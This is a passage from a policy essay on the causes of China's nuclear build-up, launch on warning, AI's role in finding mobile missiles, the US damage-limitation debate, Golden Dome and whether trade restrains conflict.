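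Zhao's best evidence is that China's own specialists were surprised. Shortly before the discovery, senior Chinese experts, including leading military ones, were still arguing that the country's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. If the threat had become urgent, they should have noticed. But Xi may have had secret intelligence they lacked, or may have been less willing to gamble than earlier leaders. Zhao thinks Xi sidelined the traditional experts and removed earlier limits on the military's nuclear plans, which left fewer people able to question whether each programme was necessary.

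Like technology, the desire for prestige doesn't explain why the build-up began when it did, because it isn't new. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have counted as a major power without its nuclear weapons and satellites, yet China kept a small arsenal under him. Fear for the missiles and the desire for status both existed for decades without producing a build-up, while hostility between Beijing and Washington grew sharply just before one began. The political relationship is therefore the most likely trigger, whether China's motive is fear or status.

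The two motives are harder to separate after that point. A leader who wants to impress Washington needs a force that Washington can't destroy, so Xi's interest in status does not make survivability secondary. The difference matters mostly for how the build-up ends, because a government that wants to be able to retaliate can stop when it is confident that enough warheads would survive, while the pursuit of respect has no obvious stopping point.

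### What Beijing says and what Washington suspects

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, it was Beijing's first statement of nuclear policy since the build-up became public. The white paper repeats that China will never use nuclear weapons first, will never join a nuclear arms race and keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security".

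The white paper blames "a certain country", clearly the United States, for seeking absolute superiority, placing missiles near China and building Golden Dome "without restraint". It also lists what China is improving, including early warning, rapid response, survivability and its missiles' ability to penetrate defences. Beijing was much more willing to blame American weapons in 2025 than in 2021, which makes its earlier silence less telling. The Arms Control Association notes that the document still doesn't acknowledge the build-up or explicitly explain the reasons for it.

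China's promise to keep a minimum force is almost impossible to check, because the minimum depends on what China thinks the United States can destroy. Beijing can therefore more than double its arsenal and sincerely say that it has kept its promise. Lyle Goldstein's *Raising the minimum* (2022) describes the build-up as a significant recalibration of China's traditional strategy of minimum deterrence.

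AI is a small part of the white paper's account of nuclear danger. The paper lists it with outer space and cyberspace as a field whose military uses are changing the balance between attack and defence. A separate passage on military AI is mostly about human control and international rules, and does not mention missile tracking. Missile defence, by contrast, has its own section. The paper gives little sign that AI was among the government's main worries, though a public document may leave out the most serious ones.

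American officials tend to see a more ambitious aim. Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reports that the Pentagon called China's recent military expansion "historic". Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, accepts that China's early posture looked purely defensive, but says that developments since the late 2010s, including a new ability to launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, have alarmed Washington. According to Zhang, some Americans think China wants parity with the United States, the means to coerce its neighbours or a force for limited nuclear war.

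The case for parity is weak so far. Even 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the United States has, and Zhang considers parity impossible for China. The worry about coercion is more serious, because missiles built for retaliation can also support coercion. If China is confident it could retaliate, American nuclear threats become less believable, and Beijing may feel freer to use conventional force. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, says that a stronger arsenal would give China more options in a conflict over Taiwan.

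That effect of the arsenal doesn't show that China built it for that purpose. The Livermore paper finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy in both its doctrine and how it operates its forces, although its leaders would probably consider abandoning the policy if they faced a threat to their existence. Nuclear coercion would require a credible threat to use nuclear weapons first, so clear preparations for first use would be the best evidence for the American suspicion.

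In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) studied Chinese-language debates and found limited evidence that China has a new nuclear strategy. They think China is changing its forces to protect its ability to retaliate. The dilemma is "entangled" because conventional weapons increase nuclear fears. As China's conventional forces have grown stronger in the region, Chinese strategists have worried more that the United States would use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a war. They also increasingly believe that American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces.

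China's own success is therefore one source of its nuclear fears, and American restraint limited to nuclear weapons would not remove them. The study also finds that China relies partly on non-nuclear means to protect its deterrent, such as cyberattacks, electronic jamming and weapons that could disable satellites, all of which could be used against American missile defences. Disabling a radar may be cheaper than building enough warheads to overwhelm the interceptors it guides. But American planners would probably see such weapons as preparations for an attack, since they would be just as useful at the start of a war.

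### Why hundreds of silos point towards launch on warning

If China built its silos to help its missiles survive an attack, they may not help much. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models an American first strike and finds that no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles would be expected to survive, even if China filled its new silo fields with missiles that already had warheads attached.

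Press's figures for American missiles lead to a similar result. Two warheads aimed at each of 320 silos would leave about 13 intact, and three would leave two or three. But three per silo would require 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. Even then, if failures are independent, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one silo would survive. By the low standard that Wu attributes to earlier Chinese leaders, that chance might be enough to deter an attack, but it would not be enough for leaders who expected interceptors to stop the last few missiles.

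Silos become much more useful if China launches on warning, which Chinese writings call *early warning counterstrike*. Once satellites and radars had detected an attack, Chinese leaders would have perhaps twenty minutes or less to decide whether to launch.

China has been moving toward launch on warning for a long time. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) traces the large radar stations back to 2009. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science says that China may strike back once it is certain that nuclear missiles are on their way, before they explode. The Pentagon described launch on warning as a Chinese aspiration in 2019 and reported in 2023 that China was putting it into practice. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) concludes that China now has everything it needs for a rudimentary version.

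China's ability to launch on warning is still rudimentary. Gorgoń notes that China has only about three to five warning satellites, and that losing one could leave the system blind. Kristensen and Korda also think China keeps all but a few dozen of its warheads in storage, and a missile can't be launched within minutes if its warhead is in a depot. Unless their estimate is badly wrong, launch on warning can protect only a small part of the force today.

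Launch on warning may also conflict with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 textbook treats the two as compatible, because the enemy would already have fired. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that launch on warning violated that promise and that every nuclear power should give it up. Officials and officers may have disagreed, which would fit Zhao's account of a military that makes its own operational choices.

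Chinese experts know that such a system could start a war by mistake. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, that cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. But the foundation also reports that an official at the missile force's equipment research academy was praised for removing security measures that slowed down command. In some of these debates, concern about losing the missiles seems to outweigh concern about launching them by accident.

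### What Chinese researchers write about AI

In a review published in November 2026, Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, found fear of American AI in more than 100 Chinese studies. The fear is partly about speed. According to Stanciuc's summary of the review, two researchers from the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less".

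That time saving would matter if the clock starts when a satellite spots a missile truck. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 15 to 30 kilometres in the traditional time but only 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. It can travel another 10 kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight, so it could be anywhere within 25 to 40 kilometres of where it was spotted after a slow decision, or within 11.5 kilometres after a fast one. The faster decision shrinks the area the attacker has to cover by a factor of about five to twelve.

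However, no president is likely to decide within 90 seconds to start a nuclear war. For a planned first strike, the president could approve the attack hours earlier, and AI would help by updating the targets just before launch. Faster decisions also wouldn't shorten the missiles' flight, so China's satellites and radars would have as much time as before to detect them. But China might have less time before launch to notice American preparations and move its trucks out of their bases.

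The studies are good evidence that Chinese military researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that Xi does. A reporter who looks for studies of AI and nuclear weapons will mostly find authors who think the subject is important, and researchers everywhere have a reason to describe threats their own field can address. Some authors may also be writing partly for American readers.

Zhao found that in 2020 Chinese nuclear experts were recommending modest improvements to the arsenal while the leadership was building hundreds of silos. Anyone relying on the experts' published work would have missed the largest decision in the history of China's arsenal, and such work may be just as poor a guide to what leaders think about AI. Military researchers are probably closer to decisions than civilian ones, since Xi has given the armed forces more freedom, but leading military experts also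 failed to anticipate the silos.

Besides the studies, the review includes comments from two experts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a major concern in Beijing, and Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing thinks AI will make its missiles much harder to protect. Neither was describing a particular decision by China's leaders. A document showing that they ordered more launchers because of AI would be far more convincing, but nobody has published one.

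### What China decided before modern AI

AI would be an *original cause* of the build-up if China would not have started it without AI, and an *accelerant* if China would have built anyway, but more slowly, on a smaller scale or with different weapons. Officers may also cite AI to defend programmes they already wanted, in which case it would change the arguments but leave the arsenal much the same.

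The order of events helps distinguish between these possibilities. The dates for Chinese events in the table below come from Zhang, Zhao and Gorgoń. The table also includes the release of ChatGPT and the start of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with machine learning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 1996 | China completes the warhead designs that the build-up uses |
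| 2009 | China starts building large early-warning radars |
| 2012 | Xi tells the missile force to become "powerful" |
| 2013 | A military textbook endorses launching before enemy warheads land |
| 2015–16 | Military reforms set the scale of the new force |
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven |
| 2018 | Xi tells the navy that its nuclear forces must "massively develop" |
| From 2020 | China builds about 320 silos in three deserts |
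| 2021 | Xi tells the military to "accelerate" the strategic deterrent |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | The Pentagon reports that China is adopting launch on warning |

AI almost certainly did not start the build-up. If Zhang is right about the reforms, China chose the approximate size of its new force before the Pentagon began its best-known effort to analyse surveillance images with AI. Missiles and silos last for decades, so planners in 2015 could have been anticipating better AI. But neither Zhang nor Zhao gives this as a reason, and American missile defences and precision weapons already gave China enough reason to worry.

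Fear of counterforce in general could still explain the build-up, because accurate warheads, radar satellites and conventional precision weapons all came before modern AI, and Chinese experts were worried about them long before 2015. So the composite argument is probably right that a threat to a country's ability to retaliate can push it to build more weapons, but it overstates AI's role in the build-up so far. If the United States had stopped all military work on AI in 2017, China would probably still have built most of its silos.

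The cause of the 2021 acceleration is less clear, because AI was improving quickly by then. But China's relations with the West were also deteriorating quickly, and Zhao links Xi's urgency to that. Anyone who attributes the acceleration to AI would have to explain why Xi's language changed in the same months that relations worsened.

Warhead forecasts show little sign of an acceleration since then. In 2023 the US Defense Department expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and in late 2026 it still does, even though AI became much more capable in those three years. This is modest evidence, because the forecast is only an American estimate and factories take years to respond to a new order. But it suggests that Washington has not detected a larger Chinese plan since AI became a major worry.

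AI threatens missile trucks more than quiet submarines, so a government that was mainly afraid of AI should move more of its weapons to sea. China is investing in its sea-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues report that in July 2026 it tested a submarine missile, probably a JL-2, to its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres for the first time. From waters near China, the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon thinks the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on all of China's submarines.

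Xi had already ordered China's nuclear expansion at sea by 2018, and the country's present submarines are a poor refuge for its warheads. CSIS thinks they probably would not survive an attack, and says that China keeps only one of its six on patrol at a time. If China rapidly moved money from silos to much quieter submarines, that would be better evidence that AI had changed its plan.

AI seems to have affected China's research more clearly than the size of its arsenal. According to Stanciuc, China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. This could let it keep the same chance of retaliating with fewer extra warheads. This research is still arms competition, and it may be harder for the United States to observe than a new silo field.

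AI could have a much larger effect on the arsenal in the 2030s. In the earlier example, China needed 200 warheads to deliver ten, because its enemy could destroy 90 percent of them and intercept half of the rest. If Chinese planners believed that AI had raised the share destroyed to 95 percent, they would need 400. A small change in what they believe about American AI could therefore double the force they think they need, even though AI had nothing to do with why they began the build-up.

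China's leaders might prefer to keep more missiles ready to launch, which is faster than building new ones and makes it matter less whether the enemy can find them. AI would then make the competition more dangerous without adding warheads. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists, whose talks help to inform their governments, fear that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to work out whether the other had attacked. If China had its missiles ready to launch on warning, its leaders would have to decide in those same minutes whether to fire.

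## Could the United States choose not to threaten China's nuclear forces?

The size of China's build-up will depend partly on what the United States builds, whatever started it. If Washington could safely stop seeking the ability to destroy or intercept Chinese missiles, its side of the competition would be avoidable. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, a 2016 article about mutual assured destruction, Glaser and Fetter argue that it can and should stop. They think damage limitation against China would probably fail, would add little to American security if it partly worked, and would make nuclear war more likely.

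### How much damage is too much?

A few surviving Chinese missiles should be enough to deter an American attack in peacetime, so damage limitation matters mainly when a president already believes a Chinese attack is coming and wants to make it smaller. To judge whether damage limitation is feasible, Glaser and Fetter first had to decide how much smaller the attack must be.

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, defined destroying the Soviet Union as killing 20 to 25 percent of its people and wrecking half of its industry. His analysts thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they counted only blast damage. According to later estimates that included fires, 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population.

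Glaser and Fetter use a range from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to 40 *equivalent megatons*. This unit adjusts for the area a bomb destroys growing more slowly than its explosive power. A warhead's equivalent megatonnage is its yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds, so a 300-kiloton warhead counts as 0.3^(2/3), or about 0.45. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

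In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. The silos were easy targets. The trucks were hard to find, but they would also be easy targets if the United States knew where they were, since 25 weapons might destroy all of them while parked and 100 to 300 might destroy them while they were driving. The DF-31A missile is ten times heavier than the Scuds whose mobile launchers American pilots hunted in Iraq without a confirmed kill, and it travels with a convoy, which makes it easier to find. But radar satellites to watch the areas where China would deploy its trucks would have cost at least $100 billion, and China could respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and mountain roads.

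Glaser and Fetter therefore assumed that all 25 trucks would survive. If 80 percent of the missiles worked, 20 would launch. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30 percent chance of hitting, about ten warheads would get through, which meets the lower threshold. They also calculated that the 100 mobile missiles US intelligence then expected China to have by 2030 could deliver about 36 equivalent megatons, close to the upper threshold.

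These results depend on Chinese crews leaving their bases early in a crisis, launching from places that American intelligence has not identified, and still receiving orders. Glaser and Fetter also exclude a surprise peacetime attack because they consider it implausible. The newer CSIS model, in which only two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive, is much less favourable to China. But China can make its trucks harder to catch or build more of them, and it needs only about ten of its warheads to get through.

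### Why trying could be dangerous

If a conventional war had begun and China thought its missiles were vulnerable, it might fire a few nuclear weapons early to frighten Washington into stopping, before an American strike could remove that option. It might also let field commanders launch without an order from Beijing. American leaders would also have a reason to hurry, because a strike would work better before China dispersed its missile trucks. Glaser and Fetter add that these dangers could arise even if the American capability did not exist, as long as at least one of the two governments believed it did.

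If the United States spends heavily in peacetime on trying to take away China's ability to retaliate when it could deter China without doing so, Beijing has some reason to conclude that Washington wants to dominate the region.

### Would more searching change the answer?

In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, a 2017 exchange of letters about the article, Green and Long accuse Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move", ending the analysis with a Chinese countermeasure as if the United States could not respond. Satellites that measure many wavelengths of light might distinguish a decoy from a real launcher. Mountain roads would slow heavy trucks and make their routes predictable. Intelligence agencies can map tunnel entrances, and weapons can destroy them.

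Green and Long also point out that missile crews might have to hide for the whole of a long war. The crews would need fuel, rest and instructions, and every radio message would give the United States another chance to find them. China could use telephone lines instead, but American agencies tapped Soviet naval cables during the Cold War. Green and Long also expected that an authoritarian government would not delegate launch authority or prepare to launch on warning, because it would fear unauthorised launches. China has since moved towards launch on warning, so that expectation looks weaker than it did in 2017.

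In their reply, Glaser and Fetter concede that cheap satellites will make trucks harder to hide, but they argue that China could buy hundreds of jammers for each missile or cover its real launchers with materials that make them look like decoys. It could also build faster trucks for the Gobi Desert, where a vehicle can drive dozens of kilometres in any direction. At 65 kilometres an hour, a truck could be anywhere within an area of about 3,300 square kilometres by the time warheads arrived, half an hour after launch. The entire American ballistic missile force could cover 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometres, enough to destroy only 8 to 20 such trucks, even if satellites had located every one at launch. The calculation is sound, but it depends on trucks that China would still have to build.

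AI has probably strengthened Green and Long's side of this exchange, because software can now examine much of what the satellites collect. But Glaser and Fetter's final argument is that even if China could not hide its forces, cheap satellites could also warn it reliably of an American attack. China could then defeat damage limitation by launching on warning, though it would risk launching on a false alarm.

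### What would partial protection be worth?

The third participant, Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University and the Atlantic Council, rejects the idea of a threshold. He thinks even a modest ability to limit damage is valuable because any president would want to save as many Americans as possible. Glaser and Fetter reply that this ability might not be worth the price if even minimal success cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, and that pursuing it would also make nuclear war more likely.

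The disagreement is partly about how many lives damage limitation would save in a war and how much more likely it would make one. Suppose an all-out war would kill 100 million Americans, and damage limitation would reduce that to 80 million. The policy would lower the expected number of deaths only if it raised the probability of war by less than a quarter. If it could reduce the deaths to 20 million, it would be worthwhile unless it made war five times as likely. The more deaths the policy could prevent in a war, the more added risk of war it could justify. Nobody knows how much it changes the probability of war, but China's growing arsenal makes large reductions in deaths harder to achieve.

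Green and Long stress a different benefit, which is leverage in a crisis. They describe a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, an idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Each step adds some chance of a war that neither side wants, and the side that would suffer less can take more steps. Even a fair chance, rather than a certainty, of limiting the damage could be enough to make its opponent back down first. Glaser and Fetter accept this logic but expect the advantage to be small while both countries remain highly vulnerable. A president who could lose 80 million people instead of 100 million is unlikely to become much bolder.

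Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority matters, noting that no nuclear-armed state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from a state with a superior arsenal. But states with superior arsenals have usually been strong in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't show how much their nuclear weapons contributed to preventing such threats.

He proposes a compromise in which Washington accepts that China will have some ability to retaliate, but keeps a larger arsenal and some ability to limit damage. He reports that Chinese participants in unofficial talks welcomed the idea. But the two parts of the compromise conflict, because the better the United States becomes at limiting damage, the more weapons China needs to be sure it can retaliate. China's build-up since then suggests that its leaders wanted more security than the compromise would have given them.

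### Why allies make vulnerability harder to accept

The United States promises to defend Japan and other allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this *extended deterrence*, and it is harder to make believable than a promise to defend oneself. A president who threatened a nuclear response to a Chinese attack on Japan would be risking American cities to protect Japanese ones. If the United States could cut its likely losses from fifty cities to two, both Japan and China would have more reason to believe the threat.

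American officials worry that a China confident in its nuclear deterrent would feel freer to use conventional force, though they do not expect it to launch a nuclear attack out of nowhere. Scholars call this danger the *stability-instability paradox*, in which a smaller war can look safe because all-out nuclear war looks impossible. Talmadge (2019) argues in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship* that this concern largely explains why Washington has avoided saying that it is vulnerable to China. Japan has told Washington that it shares the concern.

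Talmadge notes that this pessimistic view assumes that American nuclear weapons now restrain China's conventional behaviour, and that China has aims it would pursue by force if that restraint weakened. Both assumptions are hard to test, and someone who doubts either has much less reason to want damage limitation.

Glaser and Fetter think the US promise to defend Japan is believable without a threat to China's nuclear forces. An invader would have to cross the sea against strong Japanese and American forces, and would almost certainly attack American bases in Japan, which would bring the United States into the war anyway. For extra assurance, they recommend limited nuclear options, which are small strikes on targets other than China's nuclear forces that the president could order in response to a small nuclear attack.

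Glaser and Fetter admit that Taiwan is harder to protect than Japan because it is weaker and closer to China. China also cares about Taiwan more than the United States does, so it would probably accept more risk. Damage limitation could narrow that gap in willingness to take risks, but they consider Taiwan a secondary American interest that does not justify the added danger of nuclear war. Green and Long doubt that any administration would plan its forces on that basis.

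The conventional balance has moved in China's favour since 2016, and Glaser and Fetter said that such a change could alter their assessment. The shift makes damage limitation more desirable but no more achievable, and better conventional defences in Asia would address the same problem without threatening China's nuclear weapons.

Reassuring allies may take more than deterring China. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, joked that deterring the Russians took only 5 percent credibility, but reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. An ally that loses confidence in US protection might build its own nuclear weapons. But Washington can also change what it promises allies. According to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy contains no explicit commitment to extend deterrence to them. If that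 omission reflects the administration's actual policy, one of the main reasons for damage limitation weakens.

### Two large rivals at once

Most of these arguments date from when Russia was the only other country with a very large arsenal. As China's arsenal grows, the United States also has to consider that a nuclear war with Russia might leave it with too few weapons to deter China. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) calls this the "third man in" problem. Russia and China would both know about this risk beforehand, which could make them bolder.

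Lieber and Press attribute much of the pressure for a bigger American arsenal to current policy, which forbids aiming nuclear weapons at civilians, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities. The United States must therefore be able to hit hundreds of military sites, many of them hardened, after absorbing an attack. Every new Chinese silo adds a target. If the United States instead planned to retaliate against cities, a total force of 1,000 warheads might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived to do so.

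If the rule stays, Lieber and Press expect the United States to need many more deployed warheads. It could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 500 to 1,000 to the submarines typically at sea, but they think China and Russia would probably respond. Lieber and Press instead recommend a hybrid policy. The United States would keep its counterforce weapons, mainly for smaller opponents such as North Korea, and would threaten cities only to deter the most extreme attacks. The forces it already has or plans to build would be enough for this policy.

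Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief had called arms racing nearly inevitable, but here they think a change in targeting policy could avoid a costly new race. That change would remove only the American reason to add warheads. Under their proposal, the United States would keep and gradually improve weapons that can destroy Chinese silos, so China would still have a reason to fear those weapons.

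Their plan also means openly threatening to kill civilians. Acton (2023), in *Two Myths about Counterforce*, proposes giving up counterforce without such a threat. The United States would stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders, and target only conventional forces and industries that support a war. The president could choose anything from a small warhead on an isolated base to strikes destroying China as a functioning state. Acton thinks this would deter everything that nuclear threats can deter, while giving China less reason to fire first.

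Counterforce could kill large numbers of people in Beijing, even though many people defend it because they assume it would spare cities. Acton cites a study which found that strikes on China's three desert silo fields could kill millions of people if the population sheltered in time, and tens of millions if it did not. Most of the deaths would be in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres from the nearest field but usually downwind. The accurate airbursts that Press describes would produce much less fallout, so the toll would depend on how the United States attacked. Other counterforce targets, such as the headquarters of China's missile force, are in Beijing itself.

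Acton's policy may not reassure China, because Chinese officials can't see American target lists, and the United States could re-aim a warhead from a steelworks to a silo. China could see the restraint only in what the United States did not build. Glaser and Fetter suggest forgoing missile defences aimed at China, large numbers of fast conventional missiles, and satellites designed to track mobile missiles. They do not propose cutting existing warheads enough to make China's silos safe, because they consider such cuts unwise and politically impossible.

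### Golden Dome

Washington is moving in the opposite direction on missile defence. Earlier administrations said their defences were meant to stop small attacks from countries such as North Korea. According to Space War, the 2026 strategy seeks to defeat "large missile barrages". That description fits China and Russia much better.

The programme, Golden Dome, may fall well short of that aim. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of this kind would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, more than 60 percent of that would go on deploying and sustaining 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which together could engage only ten targets at once. That is over $90 million for each interceptor in the constellation. Pimpale's example of an expensive interceptor cost $10 million, excluding launch and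 replacement, so AI might have to cut costs even more than he supposes.

China could overwhelm that orbital layer by launching more than ten missiles at once. The layer would be more useful against a handful of missiles that had survived an American first strike, which is the situation Chinese planners worry about.

The CBO's estimate is for what it called "one illustrative approach" (Hussein, 2026), not the Pentagon's actual design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion. He told lawmakers that outside groups reach their huge totals by multiplying the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has kept so much secret that the CBO received its first briefing only five days before a Senate hearing in September, Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden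 Dome feasibility*. At that hearing, Senator Angus King said that protection for the whole country seemed "not in the cards".

Congress has not fully committed to Golden Dome either. The programme received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes, and the administration wanted almost all of the next $17.5 billion to come the same way. In November 2026, Republican-led appropriators cut the request in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The structure of world politics has hardly forced Washington into a programme that depends this much on one party's votes.

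### The Pentagon's 2026 review

On nuclear weapons themselves, the administration may be moving closer to Glaser and Fetter's position. In March Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal review of nuclear policy because the one from 2018 was good enough, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports. The Pentagon began a less formal strategy review instead. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), citing NBC News, says Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, though not necessarily abandon it.

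Colby prefers "rationally employable, limited options". The idea is that in a regional war where the United States had only limited interests at stake, a president's threat to use a small nuclear weapon might be believable, but a threat to launch a massive strike would not. Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* infers that this probably means more kinds of short-range, low-yield weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, another official told Congress that work on regional options would focus on existing warheads and delivery systems.

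Limited options could help avoid a race in long-range weapons, as the Arms Control Association (2026) suggests, because they do not require a warhead for every Chinese silo. However, when Colby and the head of US Strategic Command previewed the review in August, neither directly addressed whether the long-range force would grow. Limited options could also start a different competition. Fravel and colleagues found that Chinese strategists already worry about American use of low-yield weapons, and China might build similar ones in response.

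Others in Washington want a larger and more varied force. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that the United States needs an updated posture because it faces two nuclear-armed rivals and prospects for arms control are poor. In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026) argues against a lean retaliatory force because it would give the president fewer regional options and less ability to respond to several threats at once.

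Even so, a senior official in an administration that wants an enormous missile shield is willing to reduce the role of damage limitation, which is good evidence that American strategy leaves room for choice. That willingness may not reassure Beijing, which can watch Golden Dome's interceptors go into orbit but can't easily verify a change in secret war plans.

### How much choice does Washington have?

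Russia and North Korea limit Washington's choice more than China does. Talmadge points out that the United States may want counterforce weapons and missile defences against both, and China will find those weapons threatening whatever their purpose. As long as the United States keeps accurate warheads to deter Russia, it will be able to destroy many Chinese silos.

Conventional war creates a similar problem, because it requires many of the same sensors. Green and Long expect China to suspect the sensors' purpose even if the United States gave up damage limitation. AI makes this worse, since software that finds anti-ship missile launchers for a war over Taiwan could also help to find nuclear ones. Washington can't give up finding anti-ship launchers without weakening its conventional defence of the region, and it couldn't easily prove that it had stopped looking for nuclear ones.

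Alliances are less of an obstacle. Japan needs confidence that the United States will fight for it, which conventional forces and limited nuclear options can largely provide. Taiwan is harder. Washington would have to accept more risk, strengthen conventional defences or reconsider how much it is willing to promise.

Uncertainty about China's aims gives American leaders a reason to be cautious, particularly because nuclear forces take years to build and last for decades. But the United States could put some of its stored warheads back on missiles if China proved more aggressive than expected, and it doesn't have to deploy them now to keep that option.

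A president who accepted vulnerability to China would be easy for political opponents to criticize, but senators from both parties have questioned how Golden Dome would work or what it would cost. Golden Dome's space interceptors are the easiest part of the competition to give up, because the United States doesn't need them to retaliate against China or to fight a conventional war. If the United States gave them up, China would still have to protect its missiles from American warheads and sensors, but it would need fewer missiles to be confident that some would reach the United States.

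## When does trade prevent conflict between states?

The fifth premise of the composite argument, that the benefits of trade cannot offset a threat to survival, conflicts with a long-held hope that trade promotes peace. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce softens people's manners by making them depend on one another. In 1795 Kant predicted that the spirit of commerce, which he thought incompatible with war, would eventually take hold in every nation. Social scientists have since tested the idea on more than a century of data. Many find that trade makes fighting less likely, but very few have studied whether it makes rivals build fewer weapons.

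### How trade might keep the peace

War deprives trading partners of customers and suppliers, which gives their leaders an extra reason to avoid it. Economists call this loss the *opportunity cost* of war. A few years before the First World War, Norman Angell went further in *The Great Illusion*, arguing that even a victorious war was no longer profitable because an invader would wreck the commerce that made a rich country worth taking. Copeland (1996) notes in *Economic Interdependence and War* that Angell argued only for the "futility" of war, not its impossibility, and thought that ignorance of this futility made war "extremely likely".

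In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks argues that conquest brings less economic gain now that multinational companies spread the production of complicated goods over many countries. An army that captured an advanced chip factory, for example, would still need foreign machines, chemicals and engineers to run it. Brooks also argues that a great power can no longer make the best weapons alone, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. That could restrain arms competition as well as war, but it would probably restrain nuclear competition least, because the United States and China build their nuclear forces mostly at home.

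Trade also creates companies that would lose money in a war and can press their governments to avoid one. This works only if those companies have more influence than the ones that would benefit from hostility. In a roundtable on a later book by Copeland, Fordham points out that some domestic groups gain when trade with a rival stops, and may even encourage bad relations to stop it (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*).

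Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argue in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that the cost of lost trade by itself may sometimes deter minor contests but will usually fail to prevent military disputes. If everyone knows that a war would cost a country $100 billion in trade, its opponent can demand a larger concession, and the two may end up as close to war as before.

On one account, economic ties help prevent conflict mainly by giving governments a way to show resolve without using troops. A government that imposes sanctions or frightens away foreign investors hurts its own economy, which a bluffing government would be less willing to do. The opponent learns how serious the dispute is and can back down before fighting starts. If this is right, governments sometimes have to damage their economic ties for those ties to keep the peace, so a round of sanctions does not prove that interdependence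 has failed.

Copeland notes that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) does not argue that trade causes peace, despite its reputation for doing so. The book describes *complex interdependence*, a relationship in which military force is unthinkable. Such relationships are peaceful by definition, so the book cannot help settle whether trade made them peaceful.

### The statistical record

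Most statistical studies count *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers usually reserve the word "war" for fighting that kills at least 1,000 soldiers. The studies treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation and test whether pairs that trade more have fewer disputes, after accounting for factors such as distance, alliances and relative strength.

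John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced much of the evidence that trade reduces conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), they found that it did so between 1950 and 1985. In a later article, *The Kantian Peace*, which covers 1885 to 1992, they found that democracy, trade and membership of international organisations all reduced militarised disputes, and that the benefits of democracy and trade were not confined to the Cold War.

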